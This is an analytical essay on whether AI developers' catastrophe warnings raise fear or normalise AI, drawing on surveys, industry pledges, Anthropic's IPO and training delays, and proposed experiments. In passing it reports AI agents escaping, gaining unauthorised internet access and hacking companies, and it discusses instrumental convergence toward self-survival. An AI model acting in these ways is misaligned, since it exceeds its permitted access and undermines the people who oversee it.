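Most AI researchers work outside the frontier developers, but can judge technical claims better than the public. If the warnings of 2023 persuaded them, their estimates of the danger should have risen that year. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, first in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times. Yet respondents moved forward by 13 years, to 2047, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task.

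Researchers therefore shortened their forecasts for AI progress but barely changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The most likely reason for the shorter forecasts is ChatGPT's release between the surveys. Some estimates of catastrophe could have changed without moving the median, because people favour round numbers such as 5%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The figure of over half in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites is therefore not clear evidence of a later rise.

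Familiarity with the arguments seems to matter more than developers' statements, though the evidence is correlational. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. About 63% had at most heard of the term. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

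These differences don't show that learning the terms makes experts worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on the subject. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field's response rate was only about one in ten.

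The survey results show little sign that fear and acceptance rise together. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner, and those who feared losing control wanted it later. However, most of the safety researchers, who were few, wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and only a minority said never. The majority's position is close to Amodei's, but they may have reached it independently, since Field didn't ask which warnings anyone had heard.

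### What rivals agreed to

A rival might endorse a warning because it believes the danger is real, or because the endorsement makes its own work look responsible. If endorsements only make building AI seem normal, one would expect the rival to repeat the cautious language without changing what it does.

Amodei proposed slowing AI development on the morning of Saturday 12 September 2026. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Of the three, only Altman promised something that outsiders could check. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, which was to admit embedded evaluators. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the aim, with Musk posting "Dario is right" and Hassabis saying "the direction is correct".

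OpenAI followed up in November by announcing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access. That incident explains the pause better than Amodei's essay does.

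The industry as a whole promised less. At the end of September, heads of AI companies met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to adopt more safety measures. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється* (Сизов, 2026) describes the pledge as apparently written in haste. Two months later, Amodei was still asking legislators to impose speed limits. Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust liability, so the lack of a voluntary limit does not prove that the endorsements were insincere.

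The endorsements are also weak evidence that Amodei persuaded anyone. Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and Musk had been warning about AI for years. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race, so a slower pace would have given its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI was considering a share sale of its own, and would have found it awkward to oppose caution soon after its agents had attacked another company.

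### Investors

If warnings are good advertising, or make AI development more respectable, investors should be keen to buy shares in a company that issues them. Investors did want Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, and began trading on 19 November 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). It raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026).

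Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors acknowledged existential risks. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders, so the warning served Anthropic's interests whether or not it frightened anyone. According to Karpf, the company also boasted to investors of a potential market of $30 trillion.

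A high share price is weak evidence of whether investors think AI could cause human extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and has to choose between Anthropic's shares and a savings account. Both are worthless to her if everyone dies, so she should choose whichever will do better if people survive. An investor who considers the danger absurd would make the same comparison and could pay the same price.

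Warnings should affect the price if investors think they will lead to strict regulation, lawsuits or long delays. The strong demand suggests that investors did not expect these to cost Anthropic much. They may have predicted that governments would do little, which is different from thinking that Anthropic ought to build AI.

Anthropic's growth does not show that its warnings made people accept AI. Businesses buy Claude because it does useful work, and investors were keen on AI companies in general. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $75 billion in June. Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world under a chief executive who dismisses the danger. Growth may also have drawn attention to the warnings, since reporters take more notice of a company worth over a trillion dollars.

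Measuring the effect of the warnings would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had issued no warnings. If Anthropic's revenue grew fourfold in a year but would have grown fivefold without the warnings, the warnings would have driven customers away, yet an observer would still see a company that issued warnings and grew very fast.

### People who fear AI and use it

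SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. If warnings make people accept AI, we would expect many people to both fear it and use it.

These two figures can't be combined to estimate how many people both fear AI and use it, because the 85% covers only people who had used chatbots, and users tend to be less pessimistic about AI, as they were in Annenberg's survey. Still, fear and use are both so common that there are surely some people who do both.

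There are simpler explanations than normalisation for why people who fear AI still use it. They may fear only future systems, or think that giving up AI would make no difference, just as a driver who worries about climate change may see no point in being the only one to sell his car. Some have to use AI at work. These reasons can apply to people who have never heard a developer's warning or who disapprove of what developers are doing.

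SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings increased fear without changing behaviour. Its most exact measure of the gap between fear and action is a protest on 28 February, when about 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies in what the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That was more than six months before the September warnings, so the protest can't show how people responded to them. The small turnout does show that few people had acted on their fears by then, even though developers had been warning about extinction since 2023.

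### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve the next one.

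The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study waiting periods.

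| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
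| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The superintelligence figures are Gould and Bostock's, and the rest are Lifland's. All are uncertain, and the estimates for waiting periods assume developers keep following those periods as AI speeds up its own development. Even so, the estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

However, the delay can still be a strong signal even if it benefits the world little, because the strength of a costly signal depends on how much Anthropic lost. A company that publicly burned a billion dollars, for example, would make nobody safer but would still send a costly signal. The estimate of two to three days measures how much the delay postpones danger, not how much Anthropic lost.

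Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a lot by pausing. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model arrives six weeks late, some customers may go to OpenAI. Anthropic probably also lost improvements that the 100 employees could have made to its products. It is taking these losses alone, which is more than it offered when it asked for rules that would bind everyone.

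But the cost was probably modest. The delay did not affect any model Anthropic was already selling. Better security protects its most valuable property from thieves, and better alignment should make the next model more useful to customers, so the company may recover some of what it spent. Developers also postpone training runs for ordinary technical reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have been ready for pretraining in November, though Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to.

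Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already collected the $81 billion. Announcing it before the sale would have put more money at risk, although securities rules restrict what a company can say then. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. This may mean that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but the price had swung widely since the first day, even falling below $83 the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

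Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but would prefer a pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both judge the measures mainly by whether they would prevent a catastrophe, and by that standard almost anything one company did alone would look inadequate.

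The 14-day delay is probably a real signal, though a company of Anthropic's size gives up fairly little by waiting that long. The delay is harder to fake than an essay, and it fits Amodei's claim that he wants to slow down. Anthropic could have sent a stronger signal by waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. That would have given its rivals a larger advantage, and sceptics would have found it harder to call the delay marketing.

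## How the two effects could be measured

Nobody has measured how a single warning affects both people's fear of AI and their willingness to let companies build it. Most experiments measured only beliefs about the danger, and the polls could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of other news. Researchers could do better with standard methods from political science and economics.

### An experiment that varies the speaker

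Engagious changed the speaker and the evidence together, whereas a factorial experiment varies each element independently. Researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups. Four would read the same short warning, each with a different source: the chief executive of a frontier developer, an academic, a former employee, or no named speaker. The fifth would read no warning. Half of each group would also read a reminder that the developer is still building more powerful models, making ten conditions in all. Without the fifth group, researchers could compare speakers but couldn't tell whether any of them had changed anyone's mind.

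The one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 would make a good text. Amodei and Bengio both signed it, so researchers could truthfully attribute it to either, and would only have to find a signatory who has since left a developer. It also avoids probabilities, which can shift people's estimates in unexpected directions. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found that the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. That argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Participants' own average estimate was 24%, so 5% may have sounded reassuring, as one reader of the results suggested. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could have the same effect.

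Participants would then answer four sets of questions in random order.

- The chance of catastrophe. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Without that instruction, someone who expected the warning to produce strict laws might lower her estimate. Everyone should answer in the same format, since AI Impacts found that people gave much lower probabilities when they picked from a list of ranges.
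- The acceptability of building. One question would ask whether companies should be building AI more capable than people, and another whether someone will build it whatever governments do. A person can think something inevitable and still think it wrong. Researchers could also count how often participants express fatalism in their own words. Hou and colleagues found that people who had read a frightening text wrote about AI in more human terms afterwards, so one reading can affect how people write.
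- Support for binding rules, such as compulsory tests that a model must pass before release.
- Willingness to work for the developer or buy from it. People can easily claim that they would boycott a company, so researchers could run a prize draw and let participants choose between a subscription to the developer's chatbot, a rival's, and cash. Computer science students would be a better sample for the question about jobs.

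The main comparison is between people who read the executive's warning and people who read no warning.

| What the executive's warning shows | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Belief that building is acceptable or inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility effect only | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Normalisation effect only | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Both effects | Rises | Rises |
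| Neither effect | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls |

If average fear and average acceptance both rise, some readers may have become more afraid and others more accepting. Researchers could check this by also asking every participant the same questions a week before the experiment. Measuring support for rules would show whether the warning achieves what Amodei wants. More interest in the developer's products would support the charge that warnings are advertising.

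Comparing the executive's warning with the academic's shows how much the effect depends on the speaker. If both make AI seem equally inevitable, the message has a normalising effect regardless of who delivers it. The reminder tests two explanations of why a developer's warning might reassure people. If people infer from developers' continued work on AI that it is safe, the reminder should lower their estimates of the danger. If they give developers moral credit for being worried, the reminder should make building AI seem more acceptable after the executive's warning than after the academic's.

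Changing the speaker may also change what readers assume about the situation. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example that labelling a country a democracy affects people's beliefs about where it is. Readers might similarly assume that an executive has just seen something alarming in an unreleased model, or that a former employee resigned in protest. Inside knowledge is one reason a developer might be persuasive, so researchers may not want to remove the assumption about the executive. But they should give every version of the warning the same date and ask participants afterwards what they assumed.

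Participants might also guess the purpose of the experiment and give the answers they think the researchers want. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what the researchers expected to find. Across studies with more than 12,000 participants, this did not change the results. That is reassuring about anonymous online surveys, but less so about a live event like the Harvard talk.

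Researchers should contact participants again after a month to see whether the effects last. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) concluded from 20 survey experiments that political persuasion has small but lasting effects. The persuasive effects of chatbot conversations, however, mostly faded within a month.

### How many people the experiment needs

An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Suppose a warning raises the average answer by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. To detect this by comparing two groups, each group needs about:

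2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of this size would require 394 participants per group.

Testing whether the reminder changes the warning's effect takes many more people than testing the warning's effect alone, because researchers have to estimate the effect with and without the reminder and then compare two uncertain estimates. Each group needs twice as many people if the reminder cancels the effect completely, and four times as many if it removes 70% of the effect, according to the statistics blog Data Colada.

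| Share of the warning's effect that the reminder removes | People per group | Total for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 785 | 7,850 |
| 70% | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Half | 3,140 | 31,400 |

Small studies of such differences can mislead. In an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a study with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference half that size between two groups. When it does find a significant difference, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only overestimates reach significance. Researchers sometimes make the mistake of concluding that two speakers differ because one had a significant effect and the other did not, without testing the difference.

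A cheaper first experiment could leave out the former employee's warning and the unattributed one. Six groups of 785 would require about 4,700 people, roughly the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their June 2024 experiment. If the reminder groups were combined, it would also have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects of the executive's and the academic's warnings. But it might be too small to detect normalisation. Brodeur and colleagues' negative messages changed support for regulating AI companies less than a fifth as much as they changed beliefs about AI's environmental impact, on scales of the same length. Views about whether companies should build AI may be just as hard to change.

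### Questioning the same people before and after a real warning

An experiment shows what happens when people read a warning, but many of them would never have read it otherwise. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, measured how much this matters. In March 2007, they gave randomly chosen Americans facts about the finances of Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people. The programme's trustees announced similar facts in April. Within weeks, a polling company re-interviewed the control group, and a second company questioned a new sample.

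Reading the facts in a survey changed people's knowledge and opinions, but the real announcement had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. It did affect people who had probably seen the news coverage, though less than the survey affected its readers and sometimes in the opposite direction. An experiment on AI warnings would therefore probably overstate their effect on the public. Real warnings also come with rebuttals. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

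Researchers could copy this design by recruiting a panel now and questioning it every month, with an extra round a few days after any major warning. The panel has to be large. For example, suppose researchers want 80% power to detect a rise from 36% to 39%, the change that Reuters and Ipsos found in the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society. If they draw a new sample each time, each poll needs about:

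(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100 people

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, comparing the two had only about a one in three chance of detecting a real three-point rise.

Interviewing the same people twice takes fewer participants. A new sample may contain more pessimists by chance, but in a panel the result changes only when somebody changes her answer. Suppose 9% of the panel switch to "negative" and 6% switch away from it, a net rise of three points. The calculation becomes:

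(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.06 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 people

If people change their answers more often, with 15% switching one way and 12% the other, the panel needs about 2,300 people. Weighting raises the number needed for both designs. The Annenberg survey of 2026 measured a change among 1,241 people to within about 3.7 points either way. With that precision, a panel would need roughly 3,900 people to detect a three-point rise. Researchers should also recruit extra people to replace those who drop out.

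Even a panel large enough to detect the rise could not show what caused it. Barabas and Jerit compared the changes among people with high and low exposure to the news. Suppose belief in catastrophe rises from 40% to 46% among people who heard a warning, and from 30% to 33% among those who did not. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the warning accounts for three of the six points. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because people who heard about Amodei's essay probably also heard about the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Several rounds of interviews before the warning would show whether the groups' beliefs were already diverging.

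It would be better to randomise who reads the warning. When a developer publishes an essay, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the panel to read it that day and the other half to read something unrelated. Both halves would see the same news, so a difference between them would come from the essay. This would measure the effect of reading the essay, on top of what people had already learned from headlines.

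### The persuasion rate

A warning can change few minds because few people heard it, because most of those who did already agreed, or because it was unconvincing. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, separate these explanations with the persuasion rate, which estimates the percentage of people who change their minds among those who receive a message and are not already convinced. The formula is:

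f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who hold the opinion, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would hold the opinion without the message. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, letters raise turnout by only one percentage point. If the letters reached 10% of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%.

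Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, gives the figures for a rough calculation about the September warnings: the three-point rise from 36%, and the 69% of Americans who had followed the news of them. Treating August as the control group, the rate is:

100 × 0.03 / 0.69 × 1 / 0.64 ≈ 7%

Of every 100 Americans, about 44 heard the warnings and were not already negative about AI, and three of those 44, or about 7%, changed their minds. For comparison, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report a rate of 11.6% for Fox News's effect on Republican votes in 2000 and about 1% for mailed reminders to vote.

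The figure of 7% assumes that the warnings caused the whole rise, which is doubtful because OpenAI's escaped agents and the dispute over data centres were also in the news. If the warnings caused only one point of the three-point rise, the rate falls to about 2%. If they caused all of it but 30% of people had already heard similar warnings by August, the rate would be about 12%. Because of sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about −2% to 15%, even if the warnings caused the whole rise.

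The formula is less reliable when people choose whether to follow the news, because it takes the change in opinion from the people the message reached but the share left to persuade from the whole population. Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee show in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) that the formula does not generally give the true persuasion rate for any group, and they add in the published version that it often overstates that rate. Randomly assigning people to read a warning would avoid most of this problem.

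The Reuters/Ipsos question measures opinion of AI's present effect on society, not belief in catastrophe. Only 11% called the effect positive and about half of the sample were unsure or did not answer, so some of the rise may have come from undecided people forming an opinion. To study credibility, researchers would need a question such as YouGov's on AI ending the human race. To measure normalisation on the same scale, they could calculate a second persuasion rate for the share who think building such systems is acceptable.

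Researchers should also calculate separate persuasion rates for surprising and routine warnings. In a study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, newspaper endorsements influenced voters only when the paper backed a candidate it would not usually support. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown departed from what he had said in January, so it may have persuaded more people than another essay on biological weapons would have.

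### Officials, experts and investors

Surveys of the public are a poor guide to how elites respond to a speaker with a financial interest. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research on stock analysts whose firms also did business with the companies they rated. Large investors ignored these analysts' recommendations to buy, while small investors seem to have taken them at face value. Officials who deal with lobbyists every week may discount a developer's warning more than the public does.

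Elites are also few and busy, so samples tend to be small. In Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 87 AI experts continued past the reading. Split across four readings, that was about 22 people per group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations (or somewhat less if the analysis uses their earlier answers). Field found no clear effect of the readings, but this doesn't rule out a moderate one.

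Researchers could offer a developer's briefing to every congressional office that wants one, in random order, and compare offices that have had the briefing with those still waiting. Simply comparing officials who chose to attend with those who did not would be misleading, because those who asked for a briefing would probably be more worried already. If 200 offices took part, researchers could question all of them after the first 100 had attended, and would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A developer's staff could give half of the briefings and academics the other half, using the same slides, though the comparison between speakers would then include only 50 offices for each. Staff in different offices talk to one another, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomising whole state delegations, but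 their estimates would be less precise.

Researchers could also measure officials' conduct by checking whether they repeat claims made at hearings. Before reading the transcripts, the researchers would list claims distinctive to each witness, such as Amodei's two-to-three-year timeline for biological weapons. Two people who did not know which witness had made which claim would then search for them in later speeches and bills. Counting each claim before the testimony would show how common it already was. Counting claims made by academics at the same hearing would show whether legislators borrow more from developers. Coders should record claims about danger separately from claims that nobody can stop AI, since the first would be evidence of credibility and the second of normalisation.

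Confidential interviews can fill some of the gaps in process tracing because they cover private meetings. An interviewer should first ask an official how a decision came about, without mentioning any company, to see whether the official brings up a developer. Later questions could cover which options the official rejected and what would have changed her mind. People forget, and many like to think they reached their conclusions alone, so the interviewer should also speak to aides who attended the same meetings and ask to see notes from the time.

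Researchers can measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare the change in a share price just after an announcement with the movement of the wider market. One study in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review found that most of the response to company earnings arrives within 30 minutes, so a short window can capture most of the reaction while excluding most other news. An event study would show whether investors expect a warning to cost AI companies money, but not whether they believe the warning.

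### If the developer had said nothing

All of these methods compare a warning with no warning, but the public would still hear warnings from others if a developer stayed silent. If Amodei had written nothing in September 2026, reporters could have turned to academics. The effect of his decision to speak is therefore the effect of his warning minus the effect of the warnings that would have replaced it.

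Suppose, as an invented example, that academics persuade each person they reach slightly more than a chief executive does, but usually reach fewer people.

| Who gives the warning | Share of the public reached | Rise in estimated risk among those reached | Average rise across the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 70% | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| Academics, with little coverage | 30% | 3 points | 0.9 points |
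| Academics, with heavy coverage | 60% | 3 points | 1.8 points |

If academics would otherwise have received little coverage, the executive's decision to speak raises the public's estimate by only half a point. If they would have received heavy coverage, his decision lowers the estimate by 0.4 points, even though everyone who heard him became more worried.

If a developer stopped giving warnings, other speakers might replace less of the normalisation effect than of the credibility effect. A professor who doesn't build AI can't suggest, by warning about it, that a careful company has the danger under control. If people become more accepting of AI only when a builder gives the warning, the developer's silence would remove all of the normalisation effect and leave much of the credibility effect in place. It would not remove the message that AI is inevitable, because rival executives and senators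 would keep repeating it.

The factorial experiment would supply the third column of the table. To estimate the second column, researchers could compare news coverage of past AI incidents that developers' executives commented on with coverage of incidents they did not comment on. They would record how many stories appeared, how many people read them, and whom the reporters quoted. Executives are more likely to comment on serious incidents, so each comparison should involve incidents of similar severity.

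This method works for one essay or one news cycle, but not for a decade of warnings. If Anthropic's founders had never spoken about catastrophe, they might have hired different people and published less about what their models could do, and Bengio would have had less evidence to cite.
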